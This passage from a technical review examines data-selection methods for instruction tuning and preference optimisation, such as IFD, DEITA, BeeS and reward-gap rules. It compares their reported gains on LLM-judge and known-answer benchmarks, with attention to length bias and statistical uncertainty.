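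Diddee and Ippolito's results may also not apply to stronger models, because the only base model they tested was LLaMA-7B, from early 2023. They trained for three passes in batches of 128, so a model trained on 1,000 examples received only about 23 updates. Zhao and colleagues, who had argued for training on the longest responses, trained on 1,000 examples for 15 passes. Diddee and Ippolito also cut off each example at 512 tokens, which may have removed part of what made the longest responses useful.

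### What selection costs

Random sampling and sorting by length cost almost nothing. Diddee and Ippolito estimated what the other three methods would cost in rented hardware or API fees, and compared this with the cost of training on the full dataset, in dollars:

| Dataset | AlpaGasus | Cherry | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 50 | 427 | 130 | 216 |
| FLAN | 21 | 188 | 57 | 29 |
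| Alpaca | 13 | 111 | 34 | 16 |
| Dolly | 4 | 32 | 10 | 5 |

For a single small model, Cherry cost more than training on the full dataset in all four cases. DEITA cost more in three and saved money only on Evol-Instruct, the largest dataset. On the other datasets, selection can still save money if a developer reuses the scores for several models or trains a much larger model than the one that computed them.

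Cherry's running time depends heavily on the implementation. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring Alpaca with it takes 855 minutes on a machine with eight GPUs. *MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 71 minutes on a single, more powerful GPU for a dataset of the same size. For DEITA, the two figures are close, at 260 and 285 minutes.

### Selecting from much larger pools

Developers often select from much larger collections than Alpaca or Dolly. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* tested six methods on OpenHermes, which has a million examples, and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and the researchers also drew five random subsets of that size. They tested models trained on each subset on reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following (IFEval), without an LLM judge.

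The table shows average scores for the random subsets, IFD and ZIP. ZIP selects examples that compress poorly as a group and therefore repeat each other little. The last column shows scores for an extra rule the researchers tried, which groups similar examples into clusters and favours long examples within each cluster.

| Model and pool | Five random subsets | IFD | ZIP | Length within clusters |
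|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 57.4 | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 55.5 |

IFD did worse than all five random subsets in three of the four settings. ZIP beat all five on WildChat but not on OpenHermes. The researchers found no method significantly better than random, with p-values between 0.30 and 0.92, but their statistical test was very unlikely to find one. It pooled scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty, such as 82% in mathematics and 38% on IFEval, and differences that large make a two-point difference between methods hard to detect. The range of the five random results is a better basis for comparison, but it also gives little support to most of the methods.

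Selecting long examples beat every random subset on Llama-3-8B but made no clear difference on Qwen2-7B. No LLM judge was involved, so training on long examples can improve a model in ways unrelated to a judge's preferences. However, the selection rule used the length of the whole example, including the user's messages, and each result comes from one training run.

### High with the judge, low on the tests

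In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the clearest conflict between a judge's ratings and results on tests with known answers. They selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and trained Llama-2-7B on them. Their best method, RDS+, uses a language model's internal representations to find training examples similar to a small set of sample questions from the target tests. They also selected examples by similarity using NV-Embed, a model built for comparing texts.

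Their overall averages include AlpacaEval, but the table lists it separately from the six tests with known answers, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, programming and two kinds of reading comprehension.

| Selection rule | AlpacaEval | Average of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.9 | 46.2 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| NV-Embed | 17.9 | 49.9 |
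| RDS+ | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| RDS+ with Arena-Hard prompts as samples | 59.4 | 48.9 |

IFD beat the balanced random subset by 14 points on AlpacaEval but lost to it by 16 on the other tests. NV-Embed lost to the random subset on AlpacaEval but beat it on the other tests. Ivison and colleagues count NV-Embed among the methods that fall short of random selection, but it does so only because the average includes AlpacaEval.

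This was the original AlpacaEval, which doesn't control for length, so longer answers may have helped IFD. They may also have hurt it on SQuAD, its worst result, where it scored 17.0 and the balanced random subset scored 87.9. SQuAD compares the words of an answer with a short reference, and Ivison and colleagues had noticed in early trials that models could lose points by giving the right answer in too many words. But IFD also averaged 5 points less than balanced random on the other five tests, and it lost 6 points on MMLU, where wordiness should matter little.

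Ivison and colleagues attribute the split to the sources each method draws on most. They write that IFD selects more data from FLAN, while a method based on high loss selects more from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They probably swapped the two names, since they then attribute IFD's high AlpacaEval score to training on GPT-written data. If IFD did favour ShareGPT, its data would have trained the model to write like ChatGPT. A GPT-4 judge may score such responses highly whether or not they are better.

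Choosing data to suit a benchmark scored by an LLM judge can substantially lower scores on other tests. In a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and a newer pool, using Arena-Hard prompts as the samples gave the best AlpacaEval score, 84.5, compared with 75.6 for a random subset. On the other six tests, the same selection averaged 64.5 and the random subset 74.5.

RDS+ beat random selection on both measures in both experiments, but it had an advantage because its sample questions came from the same sources as the tests. When the samples came from WildChat instead, it averaged 47.8 overall in the first experiment, about the same as the balanced random subset's 47.5.

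### Random selection can be beaten

Methods with a definite target also beat random selection in experiments without a judge. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) selects examples to suit a chosen kind of data and measures how well the trained model predicts new text of that kind. It beat random selection, though only slightly when the training pool already resembled the target. In Han and Huang's medical experiment, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.0% on the exam questions of MedQA after training on their selected 30% of a medical dataset, 29.5% after training on a random 30%, and 44.2% after training on the full dataset. The gap between the selected and random subsets is large, but they report no repeated random draws.

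*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searches for a good combination of selection steps instead of relying on one score. On three small models, its method beat a random subset by 0.9, 2.8 and 4.1 points on reasoning tests. The random subset came within a point of the full dataset each time.

Selecting examples by difficulty alone has worked less well. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five difficulty scores with random sampling and found that random sampling often gave the best validation accuracy. Most methods, including random sampling, matched the results of training on the full dataset with no more than half of the data.

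### IFD against DEITA

Two selection methods can also change places from one benchmark to another. Han and Huang used each to select a tenth of two datasets, and the results for IFD and DEITA differ by model and dataset:

| Model and dataset | LC win rate: IFD | LC win rate: DEITA | BBH: IFD | BBH: DEITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 14.85 | 12.14 | 35.52 | 40.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WizardLM | 12.82 | 11.42 | 40.67 | 38.70 |
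| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 11.92 | 11.02 | 33.68 | 33.70 |
| Mistral-7B, WizardLM | 9.91 | 11.32 | 36.55 | 37.18 |

The order clearly reverses only in the first row, where IFD beats DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but scores 5 points lower on BBH's reasoning problems. Han and Huang conclude that different methods improve different abilities. That may be right, but the order does not reverse on WizardLM with either model. In the first row, IFD also scores slightly higher than DEITA on GSM8K's mathematics problems, so the order differs even between tests with known answers.

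In the last row, IFD has a higher raw win rate than the other method (5.84% compared with 5.09%) but a lower length-controlled (LC) win rate, so controlling for length changes which method ranks first.

### A random subset of matching length

Bai and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a length-matched baseline. Their method, MADS, records which neurons in a small language model respond strongly to each instruction. It then chooses examples that cover as many patterns of activity as possible, preferring instructions that produce many patterns. Long instructions tend to produce more, and those that MADS chose averaged 29 tokens, compared with 17 and 14 for two rival methods. For the baseline, they therefore drew a random subset of Alpaca-GPT4 with the same distribution of instruction lengths as the MADS selection.

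Llama-2-7B was trained on each subset, which contained 15% of the dataset, and tested on six benchmarks that don't use an LLM judge. Training on the MADS subset improved average performance by 5.10% over training on the full dataset. Training on the length-matched random subset improved it by 2.28%, so by this measure a little less than half of the gain required no selection rule beyond matching the lengths.

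These are averages of relative improvements, which give great weight to tests with low scores. Half of MADS's 5.10% comes from programming, where its score rose from 15.61 to 18.05, or about four more problems solved out of 164. In percentage points, MADS gained 1.4 on average and the length-matched subset gained 1.1. The length-matched subset also beat MADS on three of the six benchmarks. The comparison did not include an ordinary random subset, so it is unclear whether matching the lengths helped or whether any 15% of the data would have done as well.

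Subsets with matched instruction lengths can still differ in the length of their responses, which the model learns to imitate. To test whether a judge's preference for long answers explains a selection gain, researchers would have to match the lengths of the training responses and then have the judge compare the resulting models.

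## Preference pairs selected by reward margin

A preference pair contains two responses, so a selection rule can compare them instead of scoring just one. Most rules use the reward margin, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Researchers disagree about which margins make good training data, and have reported gains on AlpacaEval from keeping the largest, the smallest, and those in between. Deng and colleagues keep the largest in their method, BeeS. They published raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates for seven comparisons with training on the full data, so readers can check how much of each gain remains after length control.

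### Why label noise might favour large margins

Deng and colleagues assume that the true reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features, r(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), ω\*⟩, where φ stands for the features and ω\* for the correct weights. The better response is labeled as preferred with probability σ(margin + ζ), where the margin is the difference in true reward between the two responses and ζ is an error.

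A model that learns from such labels underestimates the margins. Suppose the true margin is 2, so that without error the better response would win 88% of the time. If the error ζ is +2 for half of the labels and −2 for the other half, the better response wins σ(4), or 98%, of the time when ζ is +2 and σ(0), or 50%, when ζ is −2. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a margin of only 1.05. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage, because the learned weights move towards zero. If the error were infinitely large, the labels would be random and the best weights would be zero.

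Keeping only pairs with a large noisy margin has the opposite effect. In the example, the labels on pairs with a total of 4 are right 98% of the time, and a model trained only on those pairs learns a margin of 4, twice the true value. Deng and colleagues propose that this inflation can offset the shrinkage. They add that training then needs regularisation or early stopping, because on cleanly separated pairs the model can keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights.

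The argument is incomplete because noise that shrinks all rewards by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. A developer could undo such noise by lowering β, since the ideal DPO model depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Selection has a clearer advantage when some pairs are noisier than others, which no single β can correct. Lowering β from the usual 0.1 to 0.01 also made models trained on 6,000 large-margin pairs sometimes write repetitive or garbled text, and their AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates fell by more than 10 points.

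The error ζ may also be systematic. Deng and colleagues point out that ζ tends to be positive among pairs with large noisy margins, and they rely on this to offset the shrinkage. But if ζ includes a reward model's preference for long answers, keeping the pairs with the largest margins will concentrate that bias in the selected data by favouring pairs whose chosen response benefited from it.

### How BeeS combines two margins

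BeeS uses an external and an implicit margin. The external margin comes from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which at the time was the top-ranked reward model of its size. For the implicit margin, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and measured how much this changed the log-probability of each response. The two margins hardly correlated. Many pairs with a large implicit margin had a strongly negative external one, and vice versa. But implicit margins from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models agreed closely, so a small model can score pairs for a larger one.

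BeeS converts each margin m_i into a number between 0 and 1, then combines the two:

$$p_i = \frac{\operatorname{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_1\,p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The clip function raises any margin below L to L and lowers any margin above U to U. Deng and colleagues set L to −2 and U near the top of the observed margins. The formula for P multiplies the odds from each margin. With U = 6, a margin of 4 gives p = 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Two such margins give odds of 9 to 1, so P = 0.9. If one margin is 4 and the other is 0, P falls to 0.5. If the other is −2 or lower, P is 0.

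P works better as a ranking score than as a probability. A margin of 0 should be neutral, but in this example it gives p = 0.25 and lowers P. Multiplying the odds also assumes that the two scores make independent errors. If both favour long answers, BeeS counts that preference twice.

BeeS then keeps the pairs with the highest P, which in the main experiments meant 6,000 of the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback.

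### The gain before and after length control

Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of the Llama-3-8B base model that had already been instruction-tuned. They used UltraFeedback and a variant, Llama-UltraFeedback, whose responses come from the Instruct model. They also tested three other Instruct models, without a random baseline. The table shows BeeS's gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points, over training on the full data and over training on 6,000 random pairs.

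| Model and data | Full data: raw | Full data: LC | Random: raw | Random: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base, UltraFeedback | 3.79 | 2.21 | 8.13 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, UltraFeedback | 3.92 | 1.39 | 5.87 | 7.29 |
| Llama-3 base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 3.56 | 1.75 | 10.50 | 10.09 |
| Llama-3 Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.55 | 4.85 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1.76 | 8.04 | | |
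| Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct | 5.54 | 6.53 | | |
| Qwen-2.5-14B Instruct | 2.93 | 0.21 | | |

Length control removed 42% of the gain over the full data in the first row, 65% in the second, 51% in the third and none in the fourth. Judging by Llama-3 alone, length seems to account for up to about two thirds of that gain, depending on the setting.

Mistral does not fit this summary, because its LC gain is more than four times its raw gain. After training on the BeeS pairs, its LC win rate was 26.04% and its raw win rate 20.53%, a difference that usually indicates short answers. With the full data, the two rates were nearly equal. Selection may therefore have shortened Mistral's answers, but Deng and colleagues do not report answer lengths to confirm this. For Qwen-2.5-14B, by contrast, almost all of the raw gain disappeared after length control.

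Across all seven comparisons, the gain over the full data averages 3.6 points raw and 3.5 points length-controlled, but the length-controlled gains vary much more. The abstract gives a range of 3% to 8% for the improvements across the models, which matches the table only if one takes the larger of the two gains for each model.

The gains over random pairs are bigger, and controlling for length either barely changes them or increases them, so answer length doesn't seem to explain why the pairs BeeS selects improve the judge's verdicts more. One possible reason is that large-margin pairs are easy to learn. Training loss fell fastest on the BeeS pairs, so the model may have changed more in the same number of steps. A random subset trained for longer might catch up, but the comparison did not include one.

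The selected pairs also helped with other training methods. With IPO, a relative of DPO, they beat the full data by more than 12 points. But all these results come from a GPT-4 judge, so they don't show whether the models also improved on tests with known answers.

### How much could be chance

The standard error of a win rate p on 805 prompts is at most √(p(1 − p)/805). For the raw win rates behind the first row, this is about 1.3 points with the full data (15.30%) and 1.4 points with BeeS (19.09%). If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.9 points. The raw gain of 3.79 points is then about two standard errors, and the LC gain of 2.21 points is little more than one. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably be more precise.

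AlpacaEval's software also prints a standard error for the LC win rate, but it can mislead. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure measures how well the regression fits, not how much the result would change with other prompts. In that study it never exceeded 0.26 points, while the standard error of the raw win rate reached 1.9. Anyone who relied on the smaller number would take a 2-point LC gain as conclusive.

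The table shows a gain over the full data in all fourteen comparisons, which would be unlikely if BeeS had no effect, even though the comparisons share the same prompts. The fraction of the gain that length control removes is much less certain. In the first row, it depends on a 1.6-point difference between two gains that each have a standard error of nearly 2. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment only once, because they considered such experiments costly and "relatively robust", so the variation between training runs is unknown.

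### Answer length over three rounds

The clearest evidence against a length explanation comes from iterative DPO, in which the model generates new training data each round. The current model wrote five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. The standard method trained on all 20,000 pairs, while BeeS kept 5,000. Lengths are in characters.

| Model and round | Raw: all | Raw: BeeS | LC: all | LC: BeeS | Length: all | Length: BeeS |
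|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 | 13.36 | 13.09 | 17.64 | 16.35 | 1,496 | 1,624 |
| Base, 2 | 22.45 | 24.17 | 23.06 | 23.79 | 1,897 | 1,901 |
| Base, 3 | 30.86 | 33.91 | 29.03 | 32.31 | 2,736 | 2,565 |
| Instruct, 1 | 43.90 | 45.74 | 40.51 | 42.20 | 2,173 | 2,091 |
| Instruct, 2 | 49.23 | 50.60 | 42.51 | 46.40 | 2,366 | 2,316 |
| Instruct, 3 | 53.12 | 54.99 | 44.51 | 48.49 | 2,860 | 2,774 |

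(The introduction to the BeeS paper swaps the raw and LC figures for the last row.)

By the third round, the BeeS models had higher win rates on both measures than the models trained on all the pairs. The BeeS models' answers were slightly shorter, so longer answers cannot explain the lead.

Length matters more for the improvement from one round to the next. Between the first and third rounds, the Instruct model trained on all the pairs gained 9.2 points in raw win rate but only 4.0 after length control, as its answers grew by a third. With BeeS, the same model gained 9.3 points in raw win rate and 6.3 after length control, and its answers grew by about as much. In this experiment, selection seems to have preserved more of the improvement unrelated to length.

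### The case for small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite of BeeS. They keep the tenth of the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which they call reward gaps. Their argument starts from the size of the DPO gradient, which determines how much a pair changes the model:

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\right\| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\left\|\nabla_\theta \Delta\right\|$$

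The factor σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the gap, is 0.5 when Δ is 0 and about 0.05 when βΔ is 3. A pair at that value therefore has a tenth of the weight of a pair with no gap. By this reasoning, the model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence and the most from borderline pairs.

But the formula refers to the gap in the model being trained, and Qi and colleagues measured the gap in a different model. They scored the pairs with a Llama-3 model that had already gone through several rounds of DPO, then trained a version of Tülu 3. Tsai and colleagues note that if the reference is the model's own starting point, as it usually is, every pair has a gap of 0 at the first update. Every pair therefore starts with the same factor of 0.5, whatever scores another model gives it. Qi and colleagues can reply that the choice of scoring model made little difference. They tried three,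 and the reward models trained on the selected data had accuracies between 74.9% and 75.9%.

A more serious problem is that σ(−βΔ) keeps rising as the gap becomes negative, which happens when the scoring model rates the rejected response higher. Qi and colleagues call such gaps undesirable in their derivation, but their method sorts by the signed value and so selects the most negative gaps first. If at least a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, every pair in the selected tenth will have one. Some of these pairs may be difficult but correctly labelled, and others may be mislabelled.

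Deng and colleagues found that training on pairs with negative or near-zero implicit margins gave worse results than training on random pairs. On the original AlpacaEval, a model trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins had a win rate of 37%, and one trained on pairs with margins near zero had a win rate of 77%. Random pairs gave 83%, and the pairs with the most positive margins gave 90%.

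Still, Qi and colleagues report gains from small-gap pairs. They trained on a tenth of each of four datasets and used GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Dataset | Full data: raw | Full data: LC | Random: raw | Random: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| Skywork | 1.84 | 2.43 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.70 | −0.03 | 2.03 | 0.88 |
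| RLHFlow | 1.51 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.28 |

On UltraFeedback, length control removes the entire gain over the full data. On Skywork, a random tenth of the data also beat the full data, by 1.5 points after length control. The gains over random pairs are consistent but small, and none is much larger than one standard error, about 1.9 points. The evidence for these gains is much weaker than the evidence for BeeS's lead over random pairs.

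### A baseline that selects only by length

An implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of a response, so longer responses can have larger positive or negative rewards. Qi and colleagues therefore tested whether their method was just selecting by length. They trained reward models on different tenths of the Skywork data and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which checks, without an LLM judge, whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

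Random pairs gave an accuracy of 71.9%, the longest pairs 73.0%, the small-gap pairs 75.9% and the full dataset 78.1%. Selecting by length alone achieved a little over a quarter of the small-gap method's improvement over random selection. Dividing each implicit reward by the length of its response, to remove the effect of adding up tokens, lowered the small-gap method's accuracy to 74.2%.

These results make it unlikely that length alone explains the gain in reward-model accuracy. They provide little evidence about the AlpacaEval gains, because a reward model only gives scores and writes no answers for a judge to favour. The matching control for those gains would have been a DPO model trained on the longest pairs. Responses in the small-gap selection were somewhat longer than in the full dataset, averaging 2,198 tokens against 2,057 for chosen responses and 2,506 against 2,337 for rejected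 ones. Since the rejected responses are longer than the chosen ones, there is no obvious reason why DPO on these pairs would make a model wordier.

Training on the small-gap pairs also lowered accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions to 61.4%, compared with 63.4% for random pairs and 83.5% for the full data. Scoring, selecting and training on a tenth of the pairs took 83 minutes, about a third less than the 126 minutes needed to train on all of them.

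### Avoiding both extremes

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, kept the prompts fixed and varied which responses made up each pair. They had a model write 200 responses to every prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven responses: those with the lowest and highest scores, and those closest to the mean score μ and to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. This gave 21 pairings of a higher-scored with a lower-scored response, and they trained four models on each pairing.

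They concluded that the rejected response should come from two standard deviations below the mean, not from the very bottom. A follow-up with 400 responses per prompt shows the pattern for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
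| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | |

The two ends of the table are clearly worse than the middle. The evidence that exactly two standard deviations is best is weaker, since the three middle rows differ by less than a point when the highest-scored response is the chosen one. The raw win rates follow the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on length control.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one works badly because the reward gap becomes so large that the model learns almost nothing from the loss. But the DPO loss depends on the implicit margin, which starts at 0 even for these pairs. Their other suggestion, that the worst of several hundred responses is an outlier, is more convincing. A model rarely writes such a response, so it gains little from learning to avoid it. They recommend taking the worst of five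 random responses as the rejected one and the best of all the responses as the chosen one.

Raising the number of responses from 5 to 200 improved the AlpacaEval results but not the scores on most tests with known answers. The score on ARC's science questions stayed at 61.4%, the score on GSM8K's math problems rose from 76.9% to 77.3%, and TruthfulQA fell from 40.6% to 39.7%. The method did no visible damage, but the judge's preference for its results doesn't reflect better knowledge or mathematics.

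Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, also avoid the extremes, but when choosing pairs from an existing dataset. They first used influence functions, which estimate how training on a pair would affect the loss on a separate validation set. In two small models, training on low-influence pairs worsened performance on new pairs. High-influence pairs helped at first and then led to overfitting, while medium-influence pairs gave steady improvement.

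Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, so they replaced it with two scores that take five minutes to compute. One is the implicit margin. The other is the loss difference, which is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained further on the validation set. Their method discards pairs with very high or very low values on either score and keeps between 52% and 64% of the data.

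Their win rates are not comparable with those for BeeS, because the opponent is the model before preference training and not GPT-4 Turbo. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with length control, the results were:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64% filtered by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64% selected by both scores | 87.1 | 71.5 |
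| The discarded 36% | 61.2 | 58.3 |

The method beat random selection by 11 and 7 points, and training on the discarded pairs gave much worse results than training on the full data. Zhang and colleagues treated the cut-offs as settings to tune. If they tuned them on these same benchmarks, the results will be somewhat too favourable.

### How can opposite rules both win?

One reason is that the full data can be easy to beat. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, a random tenth of the data did about as well as all of it on some datasets, and pairs with small reward gaps beat random pairs by only about a point. If that gain is so small and uncertain, it conflicts less with the gain from BeeS.

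BeeS and the method of Zhang and colleagues treat pairs with the largest implicit margins differently, but both drop those with the lowest, where wrong labels are most likely. Removing these pairs might be enough to outperform training on the full data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested this kind of filter while building a mixture of preference datasets. Removing pairs in which the chosen response had a lower reward than the rejected one helped, but filters based on quality and task generally helped more. Removing wrong labels can therefore explain part of the gains, but not those of a rule that selects negative gaps.

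How well a selection rule works also depends on the starting model. Deng and colleagues included a low-gap rule in their main comparison, which kept pairs whose two responses had similar instruction-following difficulty (IFD) scores, a different measure from the implicit margin. With the base model on Llama-UltraFeedback, this rule had an LC win rate of 11.1%, slightly below random pairs and far below the 21.7% for BeeS. With the Instruct model on the same data, the low-gap rule reached 35.0% and BeeS 36.4%, both above the full data's 32.3%. Two opposed rules can therefore both beat the full data in a single experiment, with the same judge and prompts, if the model has already had extensive training and the pairs consist of its own responses.

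The best margin may also vary between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs whose gap already exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold on a dataset with small gaps made a Llama model perform much worse and repeat itself. Lowering it on a dataset with large gaps made a Mistral model perform worse.

Another possibility is that the margin is partly a proxy for the quality of the chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that this quality is the main influence on the result, and that a larger contrast helps mostly because it tends to bring better chosen responses. Two rules that treat the margin in opposite ways could then both succeed if both selected good chosen responses. However, when the grid of Xiao and colleagues paired the highest-scored response with a rejected response at μ + 2σ, the LC win rate was only 28.4%, even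 though the chosen response was as good as possible. The model also needs a rejected response that is noticeably worse.

### Five margins in one pipeline

In experiments from 2024, Tsai and colleagues came closer to testing the size of the margin by itself. They studied Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method related to DPO. In each round, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote responses to a set of prompts, and GPT-4o rated these and one of its own from 0 to 6. The researchers paired a highly rated response with one rated lower by at least a set margin, and they ran the whole procedure with minimum margins from 1 to 5. The win rates are against GPT-4o, which was also the judge.

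| Minimum margin | Pairs | Mean rating: chosen | Mean rating: rejected | Raw | LC | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 41.2 | 36.6 | 2,978 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 42.9 | 37.7 | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 43.5 | 39.0 | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 41.0 | 37.4 | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 2,542 |

The LC win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, which is about one standard error of a difference between two such rates. The model started at 31.7%, so training helped at every margin, but no margin was clearly better than another. The ratings of the chosen responses hardly changed, while those of the rejected ones fell by nearly three points, so similar win rates would be expected if the quality of the chosen response matters most. Answers were also shorter at stricter margins, so selecting for a large margin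 does not always make a model wordier.

The experiment doesn't refute BeeS. It had no run with random or unfiltered pairs, it used one judge's ratings instead of two kinds of margin, and the number of pairs fell along with the margin. But in three of the four Llama-3 comparisons, BeeS's LC gain over the full data was smaller than the 2.4 points that separate these five nearly equivalent settings.

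*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared large-margin pairs with random pairs in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses during training. Its method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. A judge labelled these pairs afterwards. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Unlike BeeS, the method ignores the sign of the margin, so it can select pairs in which the judge prefers the response that the model ranks lower. BeeS would tend to exclude such pairs.

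Oh and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven benchmarks with known answers. When a small, weak reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results, win rates often exceeded 90% while average accuracy fell by more than 10 points, whichever way they chose the pairs. Selection helped most when they trained Gemma-2B, the least stable model, to be harmless. With the same weak reward model, random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 between runs, while selected pairs lowered it by only 0.4. In this case, selection seems to have prevented occasional failed runs without raising the win rate.

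## Length and style skews in selected data and in the models trained on it

Some experiments in this section measure how a selection rule changes the length and style of the data. Others measure what a model learns when a feature is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

### Attribution scores that favour short responses

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* tests influence functions and two other methods that estimate how much each training example helps on a target set. The target set here consists of preference pairs about science, mathematics and programming.

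- TracIn gives an example a high score if, at several points during training, it pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as the target examples do.
- TRAK compresses each example's effect on the parameters into a short list of numbers, and gives less weight to effects that many examples share.

The pool was 155,577 human votes from Chatbot Arena. As noted earlier, keeping a tenth of it raised the share of pairs that favour the shorter response from 40.3% to as much as 80.6%, under TracIn. Counting words instead of characters gives nearly the same figures. With 90% of the pairs kept, the shares were back between 40.1% and 41.7%, so the skew comes from heavy selection. It also runs against the usual length bias. (The main text describes a skew towards longer responses, but the counts in the appendix show the opposite.)

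The researchers did not test why this happens. One possibility is that a reward model soon learns that the longer response usually wins. The pairs it still gets wrong, which have the largest effect on its parameters, would then include many in which the shorter response won. TracIn does not correct for the size of that effect, so it could give such pairs extreme scores.

Reward models trained on the 10% of pairs that each method selected did much worse on new pairs from the target domain than a model that scores both responses equally, which has a loss of 0.693. Their losses were 1.739 for TracIn, 1.764 for influence functions and 1.023 for TRAK. With 90% of the pairs kept, the losses fell to between 0.619 and 0.643. The researchers suggest that the models learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality, and were then confidently wrong whenever the longer response was better. They make no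 causal claim, and length cannot be the whole explanation, because the selection by influence functions was much less skewed than TracIn's but gave a slightly higher loss. Each selected pair also appeared ten times in training, to keep the number of training steps equal, which could by itself make a model overconfident.

### Human votes and Gemini's labels

In the same study, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to pick the better response in every pair, with a prompt that listed depth and detail among the criteria. It agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. They then trained reward models on 45,000 pairs with human labels, on 110,000 other pairs with Gemini's labels, and on both sets together. They tested these models on 547 human votes about expert-level prompts.

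The human labels alone gave the lowest loss. Gemini's labels alone did poorly, although there were more than twice as many, and adding them to the human labels did not help. When the researchers gave each pair its own weight and adjusted the weights over repeated training runs to lower the loss on 3,000 separate human votes, Gemini's labels alone came close to the human labels, and the mixture did best.

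So an LLM judge's labels can add useful information if another method is used to choose which ones to trust. However, the test favours human labels because its votes came from the same website as those labels. The weighted models also had the advantage of 3,000 extra human votes. The researchers do not report whether Gemini and the voters disagreed about length or formatting, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to style.

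### Long steps in reasoning data

Selection can favour a surface feature even when no preferences are involved. Reasoning models write out many steps before answering, and developers often train them on solutions written by stronger models. One popular rule keeps solutions that already have a high average log-probability per token under the model being trained, on the theory that a model learns best from text that is natural for it. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested four rules of this type in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*. They had four models each write five solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, then used each rule to pick five of the 20 solutions to every problem.

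All four rules picked solutions with longer steps, meaning more tokens per step. The total length of the solution mattered much less. (Two of the rules, highest average log-probability and lowest perplexity, always give the same ranking, because perplexity is just the exponential of the negative average.)

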